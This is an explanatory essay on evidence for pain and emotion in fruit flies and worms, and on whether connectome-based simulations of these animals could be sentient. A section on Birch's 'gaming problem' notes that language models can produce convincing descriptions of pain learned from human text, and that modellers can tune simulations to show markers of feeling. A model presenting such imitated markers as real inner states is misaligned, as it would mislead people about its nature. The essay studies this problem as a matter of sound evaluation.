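Andrews's starting assumption covers only animals, so it doesn't apply to the emulation until it leads to a theory that covers both. For Birch, the emulation's status depends on the living worm's. He might reconsider the worm's status if, for example, experiments showed that worms remember where they were injured and weigh that memory against their hunger. An emulation that did the same would then have a much stronger claim to moral concern.

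## Whether fruit flies have pain and other feelings

The fruit fly is a stronger candidate for sentience than the worm. Flies stay agitated after a threat has gone, avoid smells that came with an electric shock, and, for weeks after losing a leg, react to mild heat as if it were dangerous. Several researchers who study these reactions say their results can't show whether a fly feels anything.

### Eight criteria for pain

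In 2020 the UK government asked Birch to lead a review of which animals it should treat as sentient. The Biologist's *Six-legged suffering* reports that his team developed eight criteria, and that their work led the UK to recognise octopuses, squid, crabs and lobsters as sentient in a 2022 law. The law did not mention insects. *Can insects feel pain?* (Gibbons, Crump and colleagues, 2022) then applied the same criteria to six orders of insects.

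Some of the criteria concern the nervous system, and others concern behaviour that a simple reflex would not explain. Crump, Gibbons and colleagues (2023), in *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects' welfare?*, say that each criterion an animal meets makes pain more likely. Adult flies and mosquitoes (the order Diptera) met six of the eight criteria, as did adult cockroaches and termites, and the reviewers called this strong evidence for pain. According to The Biologist, adults of most of the other orders in the review met three or four. AWRN's *Insect Sentience* (2023) adds that the reviewers mostly had high or very high confidence where they found evidence, but that gaps remain.

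Diptera includes well over 100,000 species, so an order's score could combine findings from very different animals. In this case the fruit fly alone provides evidence on at least six criteria:

| Criterion | Evidence from fruit flies |
|---|---|
| Neurons that detect damage | Neurons in the legs and body respond to dangerous heat |
| Brain regions that combine information | The mushroom bodies and the central complex |
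| Pathways from those neurons to those regions | Signals from the leg reach the brain, which the fly needs in order to jump away |
| Drugs that change responses to harm | An anti-anxiety drug calms flies after heat stress |
| Trade-offs between harm and reward | Males close to mating ignore a threatening shadow |
| Flexible self-protection, such as tending a wound | Not tested in the experiments below |
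| Learning to associate one thing with another | Flies avoid a smell that came with a shock |
| Seeking out painkillers when injured | Not tested in the experiments below |

A score of six indicates how strong the evidence for pain is, not how intense any pain would be. Some criteria are also better evidence than others. An animal could have damage-detecting neurons connected to a complex brain and still feel nothing, and a trade-off alone is weak evidence, as the worm shows.

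### After losing a leg

Khuong, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Nerve injury drives a heightened state of vigilance and neuropathic sensitization*, put flies on a heated surface. At 42°C, which can kill a fly within minutes, each fly tried to jump away about three times a minute. At 38°C the flies hardly jumped at all. The team then cut off the right middle leg of other flies. Their response to heat did not change for two days, but by the fifth day they were jumping at 38°C, and they were still doing so after day 21. Nerve damage in people can similarly make a light touch or mild warmth painful.

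The cause was a loss of inhibition in the nerve cord. Damage-sensing neurons from the injured leg overexcited inhibitory neurons in the cord, and some of these died. A week after the injury, the part of the cord that serves the middle legs had lost about 40% of its GABA, the chemical these neurons release, while the brain had lost none. The escape circuit now reacted faster, even when the researchers stimulated the uninjured leg on the other side.

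Two further experiments support this explanation. When the team genetically prevented the inhibitory neurons from dying, injured flies did not become hypersensitive. When the team instead made the damage-sensing neurons less responsive to GABA, flies with all six legs jumped at 38°C. *Astrocyte store-operated calcium entry is required for centrally mediated neuropathic pain* (2026) reproduced the hypersensitivity and found that it also depends on calcium entering astrocytes, a type of glia.

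These experiments show that an injury can change how a fly responds to heat for a large part of its life. It is harder to say whether the heat hurts, because the change happens in the nerve cord. The brain is involved in the jump, since a headless fly did not respond when researchers stimulated its leg, but a signal can pass through a brain without being felt. The experiments also measured only how flies react to heat, so they don't show that an injured fly is in pain the rest of the time, and the injured flies walked at normal speed.

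### Shadows and walls

A lasting reaction to a threat that does no damage is easier to connect with the brain. In *Behavioral Responses to a Repetitive Visual Threat Stimulus*, Gibson and colleagues (2015) repeatedly passed a shadow over flies in a closed arena. The flies ran faster, hopped and occasionally froze, and more shadows produced stronger reactions. Flies that had been eating left their food and took a while to return, staying away longer after more shadows.

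The researchers were looking for "emotion primitives", the same four features of emotion that Tee and colleagues looked for in shocked worms: persistence, scaling with the stimulus, valence, and an effect on more than one kind of behaviour. The flies' reaction seems to have all four. But the team could reproduce it with a leaky integrator, a quantity that rises with each shadow and then slowly falls. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron adds up its inputs in the same way before it fires. If one number in a program can produce the persistence and the scaling, these two features are weak evidence of fear. Gibson told Caltech that the work couldn't address whether flies have feelings.

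*Threat gates visual aversion via theta activity in Tachykinergic neurons* (2023) finds that neurons releasing the neuropeptide tachykinin help make a threatened fly more likely to avoid what it sees. A threat can therefore change how a fly responds to other things around it, as fear does in people.

Other researchers have looked for something like anxiety in flies. A frightened mouse in an open box stays close to the walls, and anti-anxiety drugs make it venture out more. Flies in a small chamber also stay near the walls. *Ancient Anxiety Pathways Influence Drosophila Defense Behaviors* (Mohammad, Aryal and colleagues, 2016) reports that flies fed diazepam (Valium) spent less time there. The drug reduced wall-following by 0.83 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much individual flies typically differ). The average effect in 382 rodent experiments was 0.85.

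The team also stressed the flies with heat, physical restraint or ten days alone, and each made them keep closer to the walls. Reducing the activity of one type of serotonin receptor had the same effect, and increasing it had the opposite effect. The team compared nine drugs, stressors and genetic changes with their counterparts in rodents, and the results in flies accounted for about 77% of the variation in the rodent results. Changes in walking speed accounted for only about a fifth, so the drug and the stressors weren't just making the flies slower or faster.

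In *Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila*, Lueningschroer-Wang, Derksen and colleagues (2026) repeated some of this work with single flies in arenas a centimetre wide. Hunger, lost sleep, isolation and electric shocks increased wall-following. Diazepam again reduced it, this time without the alcohol that Mohammad and colleagues had mixed with the drug. Switching on dopamine neurons that signal reward made flies stay away from the walls, and silencing them had the opposite effect. Switching on neurons that release neuropeptide F also reduced wall-following, but silencing them had no effect.

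One result conflicts with the earlier study. Both teams reduced the amount of a protein that clears serotonin from synapses. This made flies follow the walls more in Mohammad and colleagues' study, but less in Lueningschroer-Wang and colleagues' study. The second team suggests that increasing serotonin might not always shift the behavior in the same direction. That is possible, but the conflicting results make the close match with rodents look less secure.

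Wall-following may also have causes other than anxiety. Flies do it partly to explore the edge of the arena, and a hungry fly might be looking for a way out. The drug results make the comparison with rodents more convincing by showing that flies and rodents use related chemistry to control cautious behaviour, but an animal could have that chemistry without feeling anxious. Lueningschroer-Wang and colleagues say that their results aren't informative about conscious feelings.

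### Pessimism and giving up

People in a bad mood tend to expect the worst when something is ambiguous. In *State-dependent judgement bias in Drosophila*, Deakin, Mendl and colleagues (2018) tested whether stressed flies do the same. They taught flies that one smell came with sugar and another with a shock. They then shook half of the vials for a minute and let all the flies choose between plain air and one of three smells: the sugar smell, the shock smell, or an equal mixture of the two. Shaken flies were 19 percentage points less likely than unshaken flies to approach the mixture.

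This looks like pessimism, but the experiment used only five vials of flies in each group for each smell. Overall, flies approached the mixture about as often as the pure sugar smell, so they may not have found it ambiguous. Shaken flies approached even the pure sugar smell less often, by 16 percentage points, though this could have been chance. Shaking may have made sugar less attractive to them instead of making them expect a shock.

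In their September 2026 review, *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates*, Baciadonna, Macri and colleagues note that this is still the only test of its kind in flies, and that the flies were tested in groups and may have influenced one another. Bees have shown similar biases in several studies, but Strang and Muth suggest in *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* that bees may appear optimistic because a surprise reward changes how widely they apply what they have learned about an unrewarded colour. When they trained bees to minimise this effect, those given a surprise reward behaved like the others. Even a real bias might be unconscious, since *Towards a comparative science of emotion* suggests that in some species positive and negative brain states could change decisions without any conscious experience.

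Flies can also seem to give up. In experiments described by Baciadonna and colleagues, researchers put pairs of flies in heated chambers. One fly in each pair could turn off the heat by walking. The other got the same heat but could not control it, and it came to walk more slowly, pause more often and escape less effectively. Because both flies got the same heat, the difference must come from the lack of control, not from injury or exhaustion.

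After uncontrollable electric shocks, flies walked less persistently in some tests. Psychologists call this kind of response learned helplessness in mammals and have used it to study depression. It seems to be narrower in flies, which still courted normally and moved normally in an open arena, whereas a depressed person usually loses interest in many things at once. The reviewers suggest calling the flies' behaviour "learned thanatosis", after the way some animals play dead, so that the name doesn't imply too much.

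Flies that are vibrated for long periods walk less, start courting less often and respond less to sugar, but they still move towards light as usual, so they aren't just worn out. Their brains contain less serotonin and dopamine. Fluoxetine (Prozac), lithium and a chemical that the body turns into serotonin all restore normal behaviour. The main problem seems to be a shortage of serotonin in the mushroom bodies, where flies learn about smells. Eating sugar can also relieve this shortage, through a chain of neurons that release octopamine, then dopamine, then serotonin.

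This is some of the best evidence that flies have something like a mood. The change lasts, it affects several kinds of motivated behaviour, and antidepressants reverse it. A sceptic can still say that serotonin controls how hard a fly works for rewards and that the fly feels no worse when it works less.

### Voluntary rides on a carousel

If flies have feelings, some of those feelings might be pleasant. In *Play-like behavior exhibited by the vinegar fly Drosophila melanogaster*, Triphan, Ferreira and Huetteroth (2025) gave flies access to a small spinning disc. They filmed 190 flies, one at a time, for 3 to 14 days each (Leipzig University, 2025). Many avoided the disc, but others visited it repeatedly and stayed for long periods. When two discs took turns spinning, some flies followed the movement from one to the other.

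The researchers call this "play-like" because it meets five criteria that biologists use for play. The behaviour has no immediate use for survival, is voluntary and rewarding, isn't typical for the species, is repeated but not rigidly, and happens when the animal isn't under stress. The glass roof was too low for the flies to fly onto the disc. They could still end up on it after a clumsy jump, but the team could tell these jumps from deliberate walking and found that the playing flies seldom arrived by jumping.

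It is less clear whether the rides are rewarding in the sense of feeling good. The main evidence is that some flies kept going back, but that is also the behaviour the reward is supposed to explain. Bumblebees that roll small balls have passed a stronger test, because they learn to prefer a neutral signal that accompanies the balls. Triphan and colleagues suggest that being spun helps a fly learn to tell its own movements from those imposed on it. That would explain why flies evolved to do it, but a fly could benefit whether or not it enjoys the ride.

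Nobody has yet found the neurons responsible for the carousel rides. Kenichi Iwasaki and colleagues at Harvard have made more progress with flies that handle small balls. The flies learned through repeated touching to prefer balls that stayed still. Silencing a type of neuron in the central complex weakened this preference.

### Does the fly's brain do the job of a midbrain?

The central complex is also important to the best-known theoretical argument that insects have experiences. Barron and Klein (2016), in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness*, argue roughly as follows:

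1. In vertebrates, connected structures in the midbrain keep track of the animal's body and surroundings as it moves, from the animal's own point of view.
2. This is enough for the most basic kind of experience.
3. Structures in the insect brain do the same thing.
4. Therefore, insects have the most basic kind of experience.

Barron told Macquarie University that the insect brain is "doing the same job" as the midbrain. There is good support for step 3 in flies, which can navigate over distances and have a ring of neurons that tracks their heading. Step 2 is much more doubtful. Damage to the midbrain can make a person unconscious, but this shows only that people need a working midbrain to be conscious, not that a midbrain is enough. In a healthy person the midbrain works together with the cortex, so it is hard to know what the midbrain could do alone.

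Some critics say that consciousness requires more than this, such as the ability to report one's own mental states. In *Reply to Adamo, Key et al., and Schilling and Cruse*, Klein and Barron answer that this requirement is too strict. They have a point, since newborn babies can't report their mental states either. But step 2 could be false even if consciousness doesn't require reports.

The argument is also about experience in general, not pain. A fly might see the world from its own point of view without anything feeling good or bad. So an argument that flies suffer needs the evidence about threats, stress and learning as well. If a fly has experiences, and its brain marks some events as bad and changes its behaviour for minutes or days afterwards, it would be surprising if those events didn't feel bad. But without a reason to think that the fly has experiences, the same reactions could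 be unconscious.

### The case against insect pain

The biologist Shelley Adamo, one of the main sceptics, accepts in *Do insects feel pain?* that insects detect damage but says nobody knows which behaviours or brain features would reveal the emotional side of pain in an insect. Adamo also points out that robots can behave more like a human in pain than insects do. Faunalytics' *Insects, Pain, And Robotics* summarises another reason for doubt: insects have very simple nervous systems compared with mammals.

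The comparison with robots shows that behaviour alone can't prove pain, but behaviour can still be evidence. Engineers build such robots to imitate people, whereas a fly's reaction might resemble ours because of shared ancestry or a similar need. The small size of a fly's brain is a weaker objection. A fly has about 140,000 neurons, far fewer than a mouse, but nobody can say that this is too few without knowing what pain requires.

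An older argument is that insects don't act as if their injuries hurt. In 1984, Craig Eisemann and colleagues pointed out that an insect with a crushed foot keeps putting its full weight on it, and that a locust may keep feeding while a mantis eats it. Rowe, summarizing a recent reassessment by Meghan Barrett and Bob Fischer, explains that researchers have cited the 1984 paper hundreds of times and that it became the main source for the claim that insects feel no pain.

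Some of that paper is out of date. Faunalytics' *It’s Time To Stop Assuming That Insects Don’t Feel Pain* notes that the paper was wrong to say insects had no neurons specialised for detecting damage. Insects do have such neurons, which helps the case for insect pain. The paper also said that insects had opioid receptors, which are important for controlling pain in vertebrates, but that these might do something else in insects. Insects don't have these receptors, which removes a similarity between them and vertebrates.

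There are several ways to explain the striking examples of insects ignoring injuries. People sometimes don't notice a serious injury until they have escaped from danger, because the brain can turn down signals from the wound. *Descending control of nociception in insects?* argues that insect brains can probably do something similar, although it says nobody knows whether the brain affects how insects become more sensitive after an injury. An insect may also feel some injuries and not others, so a locust that ignores being eaten tells us little about whether heat hurts a fruit fly.

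Khuong and colleagues' results give some support to both sides. Their flies walked at normal speed a week after losing a leg, much as Eisemann would have expected. But the injury had also made them react to harmless warmth as if it were dangerous, which watching them walk would not have revealed.

### Where expert opinion stands

Experts now take the possibility of insect feelings much more seriously than they did in 1984, though they disagree about whether insects have any. Hundreds of researchers have signed the 2024 New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which says there is a realistic possibility that insects are conscious. People who doubted this had little reason to sign, so the number of signatures doesn't show what most experts think. The claim is also modest, since someone could accept it while thinking that flies probably feel nothing. It matches Birch's view that adult insects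 are sentience candidates.

Researchers agree more about how flies behave than about what that behavior shows about their feelings. Baciadonna and colleagues conclude that insects have core components of emotion, including lasting changes in arousal and ways of marking things as good or bad. But they deliberately leave consciousness aside because it is so hard to study. Deakin and colleagues likewise say they can't tell whether a shaken fly's state is conscious. Adamo and Birch could accept nearly all the experiments on flies and still disagree about how likely it is that a fly can suffer.

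Some of the missing evidence would be fairly easy to collect. Researchers could test whether flies that have lost a leg choose food containing a drug that stops their hypersensitivity to heat over plain food more often than healthy flies. They could repeat the test with injured flies whose inhibitory neurons they had protected. If only the hypersensitive flies learned to choose the drug, that would suggest that their condition bothers them even when nothing is making them jump. It would also provide evidence on one of the two criteria the other experiments leave untested. A determined sceptic could still say that the flies had learned without feeling any relief.

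## Whether evidence about an animal carries over to its simulation

Even if living flies probably feel pain, that doesn't settle whether a program based on a map of a fly's brain does. The program may groom and feed like a fly because its internal workings resemble a fly's, or because its programmers gave it those movements.

### From markers to feelings

No single test shows whether an animal feels anything. In an essay carried by YFile (2023), Andrews and Birch explain that researchers look for many different markers instead. Birch compares this to diagnosing an illness from a varied set of symptoms. For a fly, the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

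1. The fly shows several markers, such as staying agitated after a threat has gone and avoiding a smell that came with a shock.
2. In people, similar reactions usually come with unpleasant feelings.
3. Flies and people share distant ancestors, and both have nervous systems made of living neurons that use dopamine and serotonin.
4. Nobody designed flies to look as if they were suffering, so feeling is a reasonable explanation for the whole set of markers.
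5. Therefore, there is a realistic chance that the fly has unpleasant feelings.

When the argument is applied to a simulated fly, the facts about people stay the same, but the rest changes. Present simulations show few of the markers of feeling. A program has no ancestors or living tissue, though it has whatever organisation its modellers managed to copy from an animal that has both. The argument is weakened most because someone may have written or trained the software to behave as it does, which is an obvious alternative to feeling as an explanation.

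Birch and Andrews (2024), in *To Understand AI Sentience, First Understand it in Animals*, argue that knowledge of animal minds could help people assess artificial ones. Evers, in the commentary *To understand sentience in AI first understand it in animals*, objects that they say too little about the change from carbon to silicon. How serious the objection is depends on why the living tissue mattered. For a functionalist, the tissue was only evidence that the fly's brain is organised somewhat like ours, and a good copy would keep that organisation. On the biological view, the tissue is part of what makes feeling possible, so the evidence doesn't carry over to a simulation that lacks it. Birch accepts that sentience might depend on details too small to affect behaviour, but he thinks people should not rely on that possibility when dealing with a full emulation.

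When a faithful copy of an animal shows a marker of feeling, that is evidence that the copy is good. Suppose a perfect emulation of a fly avoids a smell that was paired with a shock. It does so because it contains the mechanism that makes living flies avoid the smell. Someone who already knew the copy was perfect would have expected this and would learn nothing new about whether flies feel. The case that the emulation feels still depends on evidence from living flies and on whether computation is enough for feeling.

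### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

The virtual fly that walked with a worm's connectome shows how badly behaviour can mislead people about what is inside a model. Bing Wen Brunton, Tuthill and two colleagues called it a "digital sphinx", after the mythical creature with a human head and a lion's body. It works in a loop:

1. Sensors in the virtual fly's body report the angles and movements of its joints. The program feeds these 148 signals to the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random links, regardless of whether a neuron normally detects touch, smell or something else.
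2. The signals spread through a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons, with connection strengths based on synapse counts. The team trained neither this network nor the random links.
3. A separate artificial neural network, called a decoder, turns the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's six legs. The team trained the decoder to make the legs move like those of real flies.

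The sphinx walks very realistically, with the right joint angles and coordination between the legs. But worms have no legs, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total.

The worm's network probably helps in a way that many other networks could. As the fly steps, its joints send the same signals again and again, so the worm's neurons become active in a repeating pattern. The decoder can learn from this pattern which movement should come next. Engineers use a similar method called reservoir computing. ESA's *The Connectome of a Fly as a Computational Reservoir* (2024) describes a reservoir as a pool of neurons, usually connected at random, that transforms a signal and briefly stores its recent past. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter that the worm's network has enough randomness for deep learning to "map it to fly legs".

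The journal *eLife* published the paper with three reviews. One reviewer pointed out that the team hadn't tested its claim that a random network would do just as well. The team could have replaced the worm's connectome with a random network, shuffled its connections or used a much simpler system. Another noted that worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so their wiring might supply a rhythm useful for walking. The third suspected that walking is an easy case because so many circuits can produce rhythms, and that making the worm's connectome navigate by sight would be harder.

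These criticisms of the claim that the sphinx is scientifically meaningless are fair, but they don't make walking a reliable marker. Even if the worm's own rhythm helped, the fly-like walk came from a network that is nothing like a fly's brain. An observer who judged the sphinx by its walk might think it as likely to feel pain as a fly. Its wiring would suggest the same likelihood as for a worm, but even that estimate is too high, because the random links remove whatever its sensory signals would mean to a worm.

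The third reviewer also asked how the team would have known that the model was bad if they hadn't made it absurd on purpose. This is the harder problem for simulated flies, because putting a fly's connectome in a fly's body looks sensible. Training alone doesn't settle whether a model is bad either, because, as the first reviewer noted, some modellers defend it as a stand-in for the tuning that happens as an animal develops.

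### How much should grooming change an estimate?

Evidence should change someone's mind only if it is more likely on one hypothesis than on the other. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Bayes' rule then says:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The person in the earlier example gave a 30% chance that flies are sentient, a 50% chance that computation is enough, and a 1% chance that a current simulation performs enough of the right computations. She multiplied these to get a 1.5 in 1,000 chance that the simulation is sentient. She now watches Eon's virtual fly clean its antennae.

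She might expect to see this 99% of the time if the brain model performs the right computations. But ready-made controllers produce the movements, so she might expect to see it 95% of the time even if the brain model is nothing like a fly's brain. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.04, which raises her 1% to 1.04% and the overall chance of sentience from 1.5 to about 1.6 in 1,000.

The fly's grooming when it is dusty adds little evidence, since the simple script suggested in *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* would produce the same behavior. The percentages are invented, but any two that are nearly equal give a ratio close to 1.

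Now suppose that a simulation nobody has tuned to react to threats stays agitated for minutes after several shadows pass over it and is slow to return to its food, as living flies are. Deleting the neurons that living flies need for this reaction stops the agitation, but deleting the same number of other neurons doesn't. If she thinks these results have a 50% chance of appearing in a model that performs the right computations and a 2% chance in one that doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 25. Her probability that the simulation performs the right computations then rises from 1% to about 20%, and the overall chance of sentience rises to 3%.

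No test of the simulation could make her more than 15% confident that it is sentient, because that is the chance she gives to both flies being sentient and computation being enough for sentience. To become more confident, she would need new evidence about living flies or about consciousness itself.

### The nearest real case

No existing model has shown such a reaction to threats. The closest result comes from Minnick and colleagues. In an arena with three sources of odour behind a wall, their intact simulated fly reached all three in each of 20 runs. When the team silenced its mushroom body, the fly never reached any of them, although it still walked and avoided walls. When they instead silenced the same number of neurons at random, it reached an average of 2.55 sources.

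A hand-written rule based on valence does the steering, although this looks like a behaviour that nobody fitted and that disappears without the right cells. When Muñoz Arias switched the rule off in a rebuilt version, the intact fly found 1.9 of 32 odour sources, no better than wandering at random, although its network still produced the full valence signal. With the rule on, it found 22.8. In a version based on the male connectome, a shuffled network found more sources than the real one, 23.6 compared with 19.7. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't show that the connectome computes which way to turn.

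The simulated fly's learned avoidance also depends on how the modellers calculate valence. When they added up the activity of the approach and avoidance neurons instead of comparing the two groups, all 20 flies still reached the odour after the same training. Since the modellers also wrote the learning rule and supplied the punishment, the avoidance is much weaker evidence of a fly-like mind than it would be if it had emerged by itself.

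A less dramatic result from the same study is better evidence that the wiring works like a fly's. Sugar made the feeding neuron MN9 fire 1.9 times a second. Adding a bitter taste reduced this to 0.76, and a stronger bitter signal reduced it to 0.02. The team had not fitted the model to produce this effect, and had predicted in writing that the test would fail, because most of the bitter pathway's final connections to MN9 are excitatory. The effect also depended on the real wiring, since the weaker bitter signal no longer suppressed MN9 when the team shuffled the bitter neurons' outgoing connections. But this is only a feeding reflex, so it is weak evidence of feeling.

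### Gaming the markers

Birch calls it the gaming problem when a system shows markers because people treat them as markers. He compares it to an oil company that meets every item on a list of green criteria without intending to give up oil. One of his examples is a robotic patient at Imperial College London that makes pained faces when a trainee doctor presses too hard. Nobody built it to deceive people, but its designers programmed its expressions, so they are not evidence of pain.

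The problem is worst for large language models. They learn from human writing that includes many descriptions of feelings that people found believable, so a model can produce convincing descriptions of pain whether or not it feels any. Scientific American's *Could Pain Help Test AI for Sentience?* reports on a study that Birch co-wrote, which tried to avoid relying on models' self-reports. The study was based on the electric-shock experiments with hermit crabs. Birch told the magazine that there is still no comprehensive test for AI sentience.

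Birch thinks the gaming problem "does not arise at all" for neuron-by-neuron emulations of animal brains, so he would take their markers at face value. It is reasonable to treat these emulations differently from language models, because a fly's connectome contains no human writing or information about what people find convincing. Birch also imagines insect-like programs that evolve in a virtual world and begin to tend their wounds. He would take this behavior seriously too, because the programs would never have encountered a real insect to imitate.

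But Birch's definition of gaming also covers designers, which is a problem for present fly simulations. A body trained to move like a fly is similar to the robotic patient, even if the network attached to it comes from a real brain. Modellers could also game the criteria without meaning to. If they adjusted a simulation until it tended its wounds, because reviewers count that as a sign of pain, the behaviour would lose most of its value as evidence. Birch's claim is plausible for a full emulation whose makers copied the brain and did not adjust it afterwards, but nobody has built one.

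Gaming is easier to detect in a simulated fly than in a language model. Researchers can switch off the fly's steering rule, replace its trained body or shuffle its wiring and see what remains, but nobody can remove every mention of feelings from a language model's training data without ruining the model. Simulated animals are therefore a good place to try to solve the gaming problem. *On Birch's "AI Consciousness"*, a response to a later work by Birch, suggests that behavioural markers might still be useful if people can solve it.

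### Tests for a simulated animal

Zanichelli and colleagues propose testing brain emulations on their internal activity, their behaviour in a body and their response to deliberate interference. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) adds that virtual animals should behave realistically in environments they weren't trained in. The table lists four tests based on these proposals, with those that bear most directly on feeling at the bottom.

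| Test | What would count as passing | Best result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activity | The model matches recordings that nobody used to tune it | Passed for part of the fly's visual system |
| Unfitted behaviour | A behaviour appears without tuning and disappears when researchers shuffle the wiring | Passed for some reflexes |
| Lesions and drugs | Removing cells or simulating a drug changes the model as it changes the animal | Passed for some lesions; no whole-brain fly model has passed a drug test |
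| Lasting changes of state | Threats, injury or hunger change later behaviour for about as long as in the animal | Not passed; learned avoidance comes closest |

Lappalainen and colleagues' visual model passed the test of internal activity for an early stage of vision. Nobody can yet run the test on a whole brain, because no method records every spike from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. Exact activity may also be as hard to predict as the weather. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* suggests that a model could instead match an animal's "neural climate", the general pattern of its activity over longer periods.

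For unfitted behaviour, the choice of comparison matters a lot. In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, Dhiman (2026) compared a network based on the fly's visual wiring with random ones. The real wiring seemed much better when all the networks started from settings trained on the real connectome. Most of that advantage disappeared in a fairer comparison, in which the random networks kept each neuron's number of connections.

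Muñoz Arias used several kinds of shuffling, from mixing up connections across the whole nervous system to changing only the synapse counts. He usually made five shuffled networks of each kind and checked whether the real one fell outside their range. With *n* shuffled networks, this happens by chance with probability 2 / (*n* + 1), or one time in three for five networks. Bringing the chance down to 5% would take 39 networks.

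The reflex that makes a leg resist a push did well on this test, since it was stronger with the real wiring than with any shuffled version that kept the cell types. The male model's escape response did less well. When all the model's senses were switched on, an approaching disc triggered a take-off signal in all 20 runs, but it also did so in every run after Muñoz Arias shuffled connections within each cell type. Some networks with shuffled synapse counts signalled take-off when there was no threat, which an observer could easily have mistaken for fear.

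Another useful control is to replay a model's movements with its senses disconnected. Minnick and colleagues' fly reached 94% of an arena's odour sources normally but only 2% during a replay from the same starting position, so it was responding to its surroundings, even though a hand-written rule steered it. Muñoz Arias also built a fly without that rule, and it found 5 sources normally and 4.4 during a replay. The difference could easily be due to chance, so the fly's limited success probably came from the shape of its path.

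Several models have passed lesion tests. Shiu and colleagues' brain model predicted most of the neurons that flies need to drink, and the modWorm model reproduced some effects of destroying a worm's touch neurons. To test a drug, modellers could simulate the action of diazepam and see whether a virtual fly spends less time near the walls of its arena, as living flies do when given the drug. They would first have to add the receptors diazepam acts on and build a virtual fly that follows walls for the same reasons living flies do.

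A lasting state must also have the right cause and end at the right time. In some fly models, runaway activity in the smell circuit continues indefinitely, but this is a fault in the model rather than a mood. Leg injuries would provide a better test. Living flies that lose a leg become hypersensitive to heat because overexcited inhibitory neurons die. A model with a fixed set of neurons can't reproduce this, and a modeller who deleted the right neurons by hand would be programming in the result the test is meant to detect. The modeller could instead add a general rule, based on other experiments, for when overexcited neurons die, and then remove a virtual leg. The simulated fly would pass if it later began to jump at 38°C, but didn't when the modeller protected its inhibitory neurons. No current simulation can pass this test.

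## Whether simulating a pain-sensing circuit could produce pain

Modellers can stimulate the neurons that detect injury even in a simulation that doesn't pass such tests. The maps of the worm and fly nervous systems already include many of these neurons, and biologists know a good deal about where their signals go. Whether stimulating them in a simulation could cause pain depends on what pain requires beyond nociception, the detection of injury.

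### How a worm backs away

The worm's main nociceptors are a pair of neurons called ASH, which detected the fructose barrier in the hunger experiment and also respond to many harmful chemicals and to a knock on the nose. ASH connects directly to three pairs of command neurons, AVA, AVD and AVE, which make the worm reverse. It may back up a little or further, or finish with an omega turn, bending into the shape of the Greek letter and leaving in a new direction. The core of this circuit, excluding motor neurons and muscles, is only eight cells.

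The wiring doesn't fully explain what the worm does. ASH also connects to AVB, a command neuron for crawling forwards. *Microbial Light-Activatable Proton Pumps as Neuronal Inhibitors to Functionally Dissect Neuronal Networks* suggests that the worm reverses either because AVA and AVD together receive more synapses from ASH than AVB does or because ASH inhibits AVB. A modeller has to pick one of these explanations or look for more evidence.

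ASH also acts through longer routes. When a worm cools suddenly, signals from ASH pass through the neurons AIZ and RIA, and separately through AIB and RIM. In experiments described in *Molecular and circuit mechanisms underlying avoidance of rapid cooling stimuli*, silencing both RIA and AIB disrupted the worms' reversals less than silencing ASH did, so there are probably other routes too.

The worm can also adjust the response. Krzyzanowski, Woldemariam and colleagues (2016), in *Aversive Behavior in the Nematode C. elegans Is Modulated by cGMP*, found that the signalling molecule cGMP makes ASH less sensitive. *FLP-18 Functions through the G-Protein-Coupled Receptors NPR-1 and NPR-4* reports that the neuropeptide FLP-18 affects how far the worm reverses, partly by acting on AVA. A simulation with only the eight cells and their synapses would reverse in much the same way every time.

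### How a larva rolls

Parasitic wasps lay their eggs in fly larvae by piercing the skin. A larva that feels the jab, in the sense that its nociceptors fire, bends, rolls sideways and then crawls off quickly. Ohyama and colleagues mapped much of the circuit for rolling in 2015, and *Neural circuits driving larval locomotion in Drosophila* summarises it:

1. Nociceptors under the skin, called class IV neurons, detect the damage. Other sensory neurons detect vibration.
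2. Both connect to a group of neurons called Basins, which combine the two signals. A larva is more likely to roll if both kinds of sensory neuron are active.
3. The Basins activate two further types of neuron, A05q and A23g.
4. These activate the Goro neurons, a pair of command cells that set off the roll. It is still unclear how they do this.

The Basins also reach Goro by a longer route, through neurons that ascend to the brain and others that come back down. The shorter route doesn't need the brain. *Anatomy and Neural Pathways Modulating Distinct Locomotor Behaviors in Drosophila Larva* reports that switching on one type of Basin makes larvae roll and that silencing it makes rolling much rarer, so these neurons help cause the roll. According to *Feedback inhibition by a descending GABAergic neuron regulates timing of escape behavior*, inhibitory neurons that descend from the brain help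 stop the roll and let the larva start to crawl.

### Up to the adult fly's brain and back

In adult flies, a larger share of the wiring from these nociceptors leads to the brain. In *Ascending nociceptive pathways drive rapid escape and sustained avoidance in adult Drosophila*, Jones, Sustar and colleagues (2025) put flies in a round arena and used light to activate one class of body-sensing neuron at a time, but only while a fly was in certain quarters. Most classes made the flies pause or groom. Only one made them immediately run and jump, then keep avoiding those quarters for at least 30 seconds after the light went off.

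About 30 of the larva's class IV nociceptors survive in the skin of the adult fly's abdomen. They responded to a probe at 40°C but not to the same probe at room temperature. They make 49% of their synapses onto ascending neurons, which carry signals from the nerve cord to the brain, compared with less than 30% for touch neurons and for the neurons that sense the position of the legs. The escape response requires the brain. When researchers activated the nociceptors in headless flies, the flies kicked and groomed their abdomens but never ran.

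Jones and colleagues then activated three groups of ascending neurons separately. All three made flies walk faster. Only the group with strong connections to the giant fibres, which trigger take-off, made them jump more. Only the group that leads to regions involved in learned avoidance, including dopamine neurons, made them avoid the lit quarters afterwards. A fly can therefore jump as if burned without later avoiding the place where it happened. The team never silenced these neurons, so other pathways may produce the same behaviours when a fly is burned.

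The jump may not be a pure reflex either. Yang et al. (2026) heated flies with a laser and found that silencing certain dopamine neurons that supply the mushroom body delayed their jump. The map of the female brain and nerve cord also contains a cluster of neurons that probably handles threats. The Transmitter reports that this cluster includes visual, touch-sensitive and hormone-releasing neurons, and that it strongly influences the cluster for walking.

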